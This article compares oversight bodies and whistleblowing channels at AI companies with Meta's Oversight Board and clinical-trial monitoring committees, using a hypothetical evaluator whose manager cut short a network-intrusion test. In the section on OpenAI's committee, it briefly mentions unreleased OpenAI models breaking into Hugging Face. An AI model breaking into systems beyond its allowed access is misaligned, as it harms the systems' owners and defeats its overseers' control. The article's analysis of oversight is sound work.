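Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company, but only on individual posts. It began taking cases in 2020 and reviews decisions to remove or keep content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Users can appeal to it, and Meta can refer cases. It can decide urgent cases within days.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a separate trust, so that it can't cut off the money whenever it dislikes a ruling. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Under a trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2023), the trust's funders commit that their platforms "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual content. Meta only has to consider the board's broader recommendations and respond to them publicly.

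In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ruled that the company should remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, which it was bound to do, but refused to suspend him.

By the board's own count, Meta has carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations. That is respectable, but "progress" is a generous term, and a minor change to an error message counts as much as a major change of policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first asking the board, which later criticised the company for acting hastily.

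Facebook's Oversight Board isn't much use to employees. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the Wall Street Journal internal documents showing, among other things, that Facebook exempted many prominent users from its ordinary rules. The board, which learned from the leak what Facebook should have told it, then complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about this system and invited Haugen to a meeting. A similar board at an AI company might be able to reverse one of a model's answers but have no say over whether to release the model.

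### Committees that watch clinical trials

Medicine has a closer model for the evaluator's case. In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. This protects the results from wishful thinking, but it also makes it hard for the doctors to notice if the drug is killing patients. So a data monitoring committee, made up of a few doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the drug, reviews each group's results during the trial and advises the sponsor (usually a drug company or a public institute) whether to continue, change or stop it.

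In 1989 such a committee recommended stopping two drugs in a large American trial. Doctors were already prescribing them to heart attack patients, assuming that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Each hospital had seen only a few of these deaths. The committee noticed the pattern because it saw all of them, and no doctor had to report a suspicion.

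Committees usually follow stopping rules that the trial's designers wrote in advance. One of the simplest, the Haybittle–Peto rule, is to stop early only if a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 trials. Suppose 20 patients have died in a trial with two equal groups. If the drug makes no difference, each death is equally likely to be in either group.

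- A split of 15 deaths to 5, or a more uneven one, would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The trial continues.
- A split of 18 to 2, or a more uneven one, would happen about 0.04% of the time. The committee recommends stopping.

The first split would pass the usual 5% test in a scientific paper. The rule is stricter because the committee looks more than once, and each look is another chance to be fooled. If it checked five times and stopped whenever a result passed the 5% test, it would wrongly stop about 14% of trials of a drug that made no difference. With four early looks at the one-in-1,000 level and a final one at 5%, the figure is at most 5.4%. (Many trials use a less strict rule for signs of harm than for signs of benefit.)

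A committee can also object to a misleading summary. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its covid vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee told the company and a US government health institute that the figure might be based on outdated data. The institute made this public within a day, and AstraZeneca published a figure of 76% later that week. The committee was able to prompt this small correction because it had the data and could take its concern to a body outside the company that would act on it.

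Sponsors usually appoint and pay these committees and can reject their advice, so the committees look weak on several of the five tests of an overseer. But sponsors rarely ignore a recommendation to stop a trial, because ignoring one would be hard to explain to the doctors running the trial, the ethics committees that approved it and the regulator who will eventually decide whether to allow the drug.

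### Why AI development has no equivalent

A fixed rule would have made it harder for the evaluator's manager to cut the test short. A model that breaks into the network in 1% of attempts on average has about a 37% chance of failing all of its first 100 attempts, but only about a 5% chance of failing all 300. A manager who can end a test while the results look good can therefore quite easily get a reassuring answer about a dangerous model, even without meaning to.

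AI companies set some danger thresholds in advance, but OpenAI and Google rely partly on judgement to decide whether a model has crossed one. Clinical trials count deaths or heart attacks, which are fairly easy to recognise. AI companies can't wait for the harm itself, because the tests are meant to avoid it. Models also change as training continues, while a pill stays the same throughout a trial.

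These problems make a stopping rule harder to write, but the lack of a gatekeeper may matter more. A drug company must show its trial results to a regulator before it can sell the drug. No US law requires an AI company to get approval before releasing a model, so a company that ignored a monitoring committee might have to explain itself only to the committee. A company that obeyed its committee and held back a model might lose customers to a rival that had no committee.

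A company could still adopt a simple version for the evaluator's test. The plan might call for 300 attempts, with the logs going straight to three outside experts. If any attempt succeeded, or if later attempts got further than early ones by a set margin, the company would delay the launch until the experts had reviewed the results. Nobody could shorten the test without giving the experts a written reason. The evaluator wouldn't need to complain to trigger a review, so nobody could accuse her of complaining.

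Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes something similar for boards. Companies should decide beforehand who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and what must change before work resumes. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release. Sharma would also have the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay, because a safeguard is ineffective if the company can't afford to use it.

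### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to stop a release. When the company created it in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to check. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general gave the committee the power to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore act in a dispute about acceptable risk without finding that a rule was broken. A similar committee at the evaluator's company could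 decide that a 3% ceiling on the success rate was too high.

The chief executive still decides unless the committee intervenes, though, and the committee can't intervene until it hears about a problem. Halting releases also won't prevent every accident, because unreleased models can cause them too, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the business, but many people sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the agreement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. OpenAI has partly addressed her worry about profits by keeping Kolter off the commercial board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026,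 attends the commercial board's meetings but has no vote there.

Even with separate directors, the foundation still owns 26% of the business, a stake worth about $220 billion at August's valuation. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value would therefore leave the foundation with less to give away.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how the committee uses its powers. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but its head of safety systems explained the decision, and it's unclear what part the committee played. The committee could publish the number of releases it has delayed without revealing anything else about them.

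The agreement may not last, either. If the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works mainly by choosing directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), prepared for its share offering, describes it as an independent body of "financially disinterested" trustees. The trust has five seats, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Trustees may not directly hold the company's stock.

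The trust owns a single share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The share pays nothing and has no expiry date. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds another single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the other three directors. That share disappears once the company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

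The trust can't choose directors entirely freely. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, says that for one of the four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's appointment, or a removal made without alleging misconduct, and put the matter to a vote of employees. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. She is also a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

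In late October one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the chief executive could usually break a tie under the company's charter before the offering. If that rule still applied, the trust had no majority in practice until it filled the seat.

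Even if the evaluator persuaded the trustees that a launch was dangerous, the trustees usually couldn't order the company to stop. They could advise management and ask the directors they had chosen to intervene. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and hope the new ones voted to overrule the chief executive. The threat of replacement would be powerful in a long dispute, but a week is very little time to carry it out.

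The trust can directly veto only risk reports that rely heavily on the danger rivals already create. It also receives advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. Employees' feedback on risk reports goes to the chief executive and then to the trust, so the evaluator can reach the trust, but not privately.

The trust's publicly known uses of its powers are mostly appointments. For example, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to its board. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, now make up the board's safety and risk committee. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) also closes with a commentary from the trust. The trust has not publicly removed a director or rejected a risk report.

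### Who could overrule the trust?

Critics have long doubted that the trust could do anything Anthropic's shareholders disliked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that outsiders could not check because the company had not published the details. On 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report published in German by Bilanz, still called the trust opaque. Four days later Anthropic published the trust agreement with its share-offering documents, which answered the complaint about secrecy.

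Anthropic had disclosed some of the rules earlier. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trustees and shareholders could change the arrangement together, as could the trustees and directors until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. This last rule guarded against trustees who misused their power, which is a reasonable aim, but investors who stood to lose money from a delay could also have used it.

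The share offering changed who holds the votes. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure is now very difficult because several parties have to agree. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Both may be right, since the parties who would have to agree may all work at Anthropic.

Employees may be a weaker check on the trust than they seem. Many joined the company out of concern about safety, but many also own valuable shares, and in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board. If Anthropic's trustees ever confronted its founders over a launch, employees might well vote for the founders.

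The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the trust agreement, but ordinary shareholders have little power to do so. According to Sharma, an investor or group can enforce it in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected, that stake would be worth $150 billion, or somewhat less because non-voting shares don't count, so an evaluator with a normal employee's holding could not sue.

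Kevin Frazier, who proposed the hotline for AI staff, told Stokel-Walker that the trustee arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four in office in October were a global health leader, a national security expert, a former head of the US Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. They could hire advisers, and the physicist, Christopher Stubbs, has long advised the government on technology. But any of them would find it difficult to judge whether the evaluator's later attempts came dangerously close to success. Christiano, who could have judged it, was one of the original trustees and now serves at OpenAI's foundation.

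The ban on holding stock protects trustees' independence only while they serve. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job influenced his work as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to avoid upsetting its leaders. A rule barring trustees from joining the company for several years after they leave the trust would help.

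### Seeing and stopping

| Test | Meta's Oversight Board | Data monitoring committee | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The board's own trustees | Usually the sponsor | The foundation's board | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| Who pays, or has a stake? | Meta, through a separate trust | The sponsor pays; members have no stake in the drug | The foundation owns 26% of the business | Trustees may not directly hold stock |
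| What can it see? | Disputed posts and Meta's answers | Full results for each group | Mostly what OpenAI shows it | Risk reports and notice of some major steps |
| Does it understand the work? | Yes, for questions about speech | Yes | Its chair does | Only partly |
| What can it stop? | Individual posts | Nothing directly, but sponsors usually follow its advice | A model's release | Some risk reports; it can also replace directors |

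OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust have more formal power than a data monitoring committee, but they know less. If OpenAI's committee received only the manager's summary of the evaluator's test, it would see 100 failed attempts and have no reason to use its veto. A monitoring committee would receive the plan and the logs, so it would notice that 200 attempts were missing.

This gap would be fairly easy to close. OpenAI's committee can already require changes to safety procedures, so it could require the company to register each major test plan with the committee and send it the complete results before a launch. Anthropic's trustees have no such general power, but they could ask their appointees on the board to insist on the same requirement.

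## The reporting channels AI companies have now

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release and Anthropic's trustees can replace directors, but they can act on an employee's complaint only if it reaches them. Complaints usually start lower in the company, in a reporting channel. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the rules for their channels, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published only parts of theirs. As far as outsiders can tell, the person who first judges a report works for the executives whose decision the employee is questioning, and at Anthropic that person may have helped make the decision.

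### Anthropic's anonymous channel

Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier company to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, although a California law requiring an anonymous channel took effect two weeks later.

If the evaluator worked at Anthropic, her report would go roughly like this:

1. She describes the shortened test through a hotline run by NAVEX. She doesn't have to give her name, and investigators can still send her questions.
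2. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders. If she is complaining about the officer's own behaviour, it goes to the company's president instead.
3. The officer looks into whether Anthropic has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy.
4. The officer periodically updates the board.

The second step is the weak point, because the officer and the chief executive together decide whether to launch. An officer who learned that a manager had left out 200 attempts might be furious and order the full test, but would also have to admit, days before the launch, that the decision was based on a misleading summary. If the evaluator thought the officer had accepted the summary too easily, her report would go to Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister.

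The evaluator might not be able to use the channel, because it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic, that policy's danger thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated AI research. Cyberattacks come under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to comply with California law. So she could perhaps report that a bioweapons test was cut short, but she might not be able to report the same about a test of whether the model can break into a network. She could argue that the misleading summary ended up in one of the risk reports the policy requires, but that is an indirect way to complain about a missing test.

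Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under policies it had not published when AIWI checked. Staff can also report harmful uses of Anthropic's products through an emergency alert system and raise safety concerns in a general forum. Anthropic describes only the hotline as anonymous.

In March 2026, Anthropic revised its reporting policy to add more ways to report and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally may reduce the evaluator's uncertainty and would be a good first step. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have changed its reporting policy since.

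### OpenAI's Integrity Line

OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. Staff can report through the Integrity Line, which has taken anonymous reports since April 2024, or go directly to the Compliance team that runs it. The policy that OpenAI (2026) published has two categories of concern, which lead to very different treatment:

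| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of the law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| Is there a formal investigation? | Yes, if the allegation is credible | No |
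| Deadlines | Acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30 days, in normal circumstances | None given |
| Where it may go next | The appropriate manager, and sometimes the board's Audit Committee | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

The evaluator's complaint could fall into either category. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but an intentional breach of a safety policy counts as misconduct. To get a formal investigation, she may therefore have to allege that the manager knowingly broke a rule, which is much harder to show than the missing attempts.

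AIWI counted the new deadlines among the policy's three most important improvements, but they appear only in the section on misconduct. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises to notify the employee once the review is over but doesn't say how long the review should take. Even a 30-day deadline would fall about three weeks after the evaluator's launch.

When Compliance reviews a safety concern, it asks whether the right people are making the decision "based on sufficient information". This helps the evaluator because leadership doesn't know about the missing attempts. It would help her much less if leadership had seen everything and accepted a 3% ceiling on the success rate, because Compliance could then conclude that the appropriate people had made a business or policy decision, and close the matter. The process is therefore better suited to correcting the facts than to reopening a dispute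 about acceptable risk.

In its policy, OpenAI also asks staff to consider whether a decision they dislike was well intended, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, OpenAI tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is fair advice, but an employee who wasn't in the launch meeting can't easily tell how good the debate was.

The most valuable part of the policy is that Compliance can refer a concern to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. But Compliance decides whether to make the referral, and the policy gives the evaluator no right to insist on one. Compliance tracks every concern, so it could notice if four of her colleagues also wrote in about the test, but the policy doesn't require it to combine their reports.

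Staff can also go to a government agency without telling OpenAI first. Going to anyone else is riskier. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and using unauthorised communication channels as misconduct, and OpenAI cited mishandling of sensitive information as the reason for the October 2026 dismissals. An employee who wants an outside expert's opinion on a test therefore needs to know what she may share and with whom.

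### What AIWI found missing

AIWI made 13 recommendations after studying OpenAI's older policy. It judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called this assessment preliminary, and "at least partly" could mean anything from barely to fully. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the feedback arrived, so the changes can't all be attributed to AIWI's recommendations.

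Apart from the missing appeal and the doubts about Compliance's independence, AIWI's main worry was whether employees could enforce OpenAI's promises. Most American technology workers' contracts let employers dismiss them at any time for almost any lawful reason. A promise not to retaliate may add little to their legal protection unless the company makes it binding. OpenAI also doesn't rule out using lawyer–client privilege to withhold investigation records that an employee might need in a lawsuit. Its promise to seek consent before revealing who made a report appears only in the appendix for staff in the European Union.

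No frontier company regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. In a 2024 study cited in AIWI's *AI Companies*, 54% of 70 Dutch companies published such statistics, so it is reasonable to ask AI companies to do the same. Anthropic has come closest by committing to internal and external reviews of how well its policy works.

Many employees don't know the rules. One told AIWI that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former employee claimed that managers automatically found out when somebody took the training on internal whistleblowing. These are anonymous accounts from people who chose to talk to a whistleblowing charity, so they don't show how common such worries are, but a company could easily find out by surveying its staff.

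### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google's public code of conduct and several unpublished internal policies cover Google DeepMind's staff. The best account of the internal policies comes from Google's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI and grades companies on safety. In the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google made the most generous promises of any company. It said it would acknowledge a report within seven days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. If it missed a deadline, the employee could take the report to someone above the investigators or to a regulator.

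Google also got the highest average score in Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), with 4.9 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for OpenAI and 4.7 for Anthropic. These differences are too small to matter, and the scores predate both newly published policies. But in the same analysis, Google scored zero out of ten for acknowledging reports within seven days and two for giving feedback within three months. The graders apparently didn't find enough evidence for what Google had claimed in the survey. AIWI also cites a comparison of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked in the bottom three.

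Meta has a hotline and mentions a whistleblowing policy in its code of conduct. It scored 2.2 in 2025 and got no points for protections specific to AI safety. In 2026 it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called the quality of its policy "reasonable" but said Meta's treatment of critics undermined it.

The best-known of those critics is Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who wrote a book about the company. Meta obtained an order stopping her from promoting it. A British member of parliament said she faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach, according to Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily. Her case did not involve AI testing, but an evaluator at Meta would probably think of it before the code of conduct.

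xAI keeps its policy private because, it told the institute, the policy "only applies to xAI employees". This is an odd reason, since every company's policy is mainly for its own staff. By xAI's account in 2025, the policy covered only breaches of the law and set no deadlines, and staff could report to a manager, the personnel department, the company's lawyers or a public authority. The evaluator would have had to find a law that the shortened test broke. In 2026 xAI didn't answer the survey at all.

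Karl Koch of AIWI told Transformer that one AI company, which he wouldn't name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign to get companies to publish their whistleblowing policies (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

### Who judges the report

Meta has disclosed too little to include here. The assessment below applies the five tests of an overseer to the other four companies. The answers for Google and xAI are based on what they told the Future of Life Institute in 2025.

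| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who first judges a report? | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about the officer | Compliance, with subject-matter experts | Compliance, legal or personnel staff | Compliance or legal staff |
| Does that person answer to the executives whose decision is in question? | Yes, and the officer shares in launch decisions | Apparently | Apparently, though a board committee shares oversight | Apparently |
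| Who appoints and removes it? | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Who pays it? | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| What can it see? | Probably whatever the officer asks for | Documents and interviews in misconduct cases; unclear for safety concerns | Unclear | Unclear |
| Does it understand the technology? | Yes | Through the experts it consults | Yes, by Google's account | Unclear |
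| What can it stop? | A launch, if the officer objects and the chief executive gives way | Nothing itself, but it can refer a concern to a committee that can halt a release | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The person who handles reports at Anthropic has the knowledge and authority to fix a problem quickly, but has to review a decision they helped to make. OpenAI's Compliance team is less involved in the launch decision, but it depends on experts to understand a complaint and on others to act on it. AIWI couldn't tell whether those experts come from inside or outside the company. If they come from the team that built the model, the review loses much of its added independence.

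All four companies told the institute that their investigators can look into senior managers and hire outside experts without asking permission. Investigators may still hesitate to use these powers against executives who can fire them. It would help if only the board's independent directors could fire the person who judges reports.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to have an internal channel for staff to report catastrophic risks and breaches of the act anonymously. Developers must also give monthly updates to the person who made a report, pass reports to their officers and directors every quarter, tell employees about their rights once a year, and have a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy mentions none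 of these four duties, though the company may carry them out anyway.

The quarterly reports could matter most, because they let directors learn about complaints that executives would rather ignore. But a complaint filed a week before a launch might not reach the directors for almost three months. Monthly updates are also too slow for the evaluator, and the law doesn't require the company to delay anything while it investigates.

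SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator clearly qualifies, but the colleague who overheard the manager talking about the schedule might not if his own job was to plan the marketing. AIWI praised OpenAI for letting anyone use its anonymous channel for these concerns, but opening a hotline to everyone doesn't extend SB 53's protection to them.

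An older California law, Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, covers more people. It protects any employee who reports a violation of any law to the government or within the company. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking a framework may now count as breaking the law. If the evaluator's company had promised in its framework to run all 300 attempts, the older law might protect the marketing planner after all.

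### Dangers that break no law

Suppose instead that the company never promised 300 attempts, and the launch is reckless but legal. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research organisation LawAI, identifies the lack of protection in such cases as the most important gap in the older Californian law. In its example, a company's tests show that, after a little tampering, a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and no rule forbids it, an employee who warns the government has reported no violation, so section 1102.5 doesn't protect her.

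SB 53 narrows the gap by protecting safety staff who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has broken a law. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and only if the harm would come about in one of a few listed ways. LawAI pointed out that a draft of the law would not have covered a model that gave excellent instructions for attacks with conventional explosives, and the final list doesn't include such instructions either.

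The evaluator would need reasonable grounds to think that a model able to break into one well-defended network could cause a disaster on that scale. She would have a decent argument if the test network resembled a power company's, but a weaker one if it resembled an ordinary office's, even though an attacker could use the same model on thousands of offices. She would have to make this judgement before reporting, with little way of knowing how a court will read a new law.

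Illinois has a simpler whistleblower law, which protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. It doesn't set a minimum number of casualties or limit protection to listed types of catastrophe. Such a broad rule would also protect some mistaken reports, but an agency that receives one in confidence can take no further action.

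Employees can also be liable for revealing trade secrets. Federal law gives them immunity if they do so in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An evaluator who gives an official the logs of a dangerous but legal model can't safely rely on that immunity. She could first describe the problem in general terms and ask a lawyer before handing over any documents.

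Securities law may offer another route at a company that sells shares to the public. If the company told investors that it tests every model thoroughly, cutting a test short might make that statement misleading. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, advised companies that regulators still cared about companies' statements about AI, despite less enforcement overall and smaller awards for whistleblowers. However, the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, one of the main securities laws, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who told only her own company would have to rely on other laws for protection.

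### Europe

An evaluator in Dublin would have different rights from one in San Francisco. A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of European law, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. It also gives employers seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond. According to Longterm Wiki, the EU AI Act's own whistleblower protections were due to take effect in August 2026. In late 2025, the EU opened a secure online tool for reports about AI companies.

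European law can also protect someone who goes to the press, which the two California laws don't. According to OpenAI's appendix for EU staff, the employee must have reported the problem without getting a proper response in time, or have reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger, or fear that the authorities would expose her to retaliation or that someone would destroy the evidence. A launch in a week might meet the imminent danger condition.

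The directive mostly covers breaches of the law, so it has the same gap as section 1102.5. Ireland's rules are broader, and OpenAI's appendix for Irish staff lists actions that endanger health, safety or the environment among the wrongdoings they can report. If two OpenAI evaluators had the same worry about the same logs, the law might protect only the one in Dublin for reporting it.

### The bill in Congress

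A federal law could remove such differences within the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support, but it had not become law by mid-July 2026. Transformer had thought the bill unlikely to pass soon because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI.

The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a danger to their managers, a regulator or a member of Congress. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. To win a retaliation case, an employee would have to show that her report contributed to the punishment. If she won, she could get her job back and double her lost pay. A company couldn't use a confidentiality agreement to take these rights away.

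Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but found several gaps in it. It covers breaches of federal law but not of state law, although states have written most of the rules on frontier AI. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would get federal protection only if the report also revealed a federal violation or a substantial danger. The bill doesn't protect people who refuse illegal orders, and it doesn't stop employers from retaliating through a worker's visa. It also leaves out many outside evaluators because they work for a testing organisation and not for the AI company, even though they may be the only people besides the company's staff who have seen the model before its release.

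The bill's most troublesome gap is in the part that covers dangers that break no law. The bill protects an employee who reports a substantial and specific danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it, which the bill doesn't define. In the evaluator's case, the manager could run ten more attempts, add a line about them to the summary and call that a response. The evaluator would then have to persuade a court that ten attempts weren't enough, which is the same dispute that got her into trouble.
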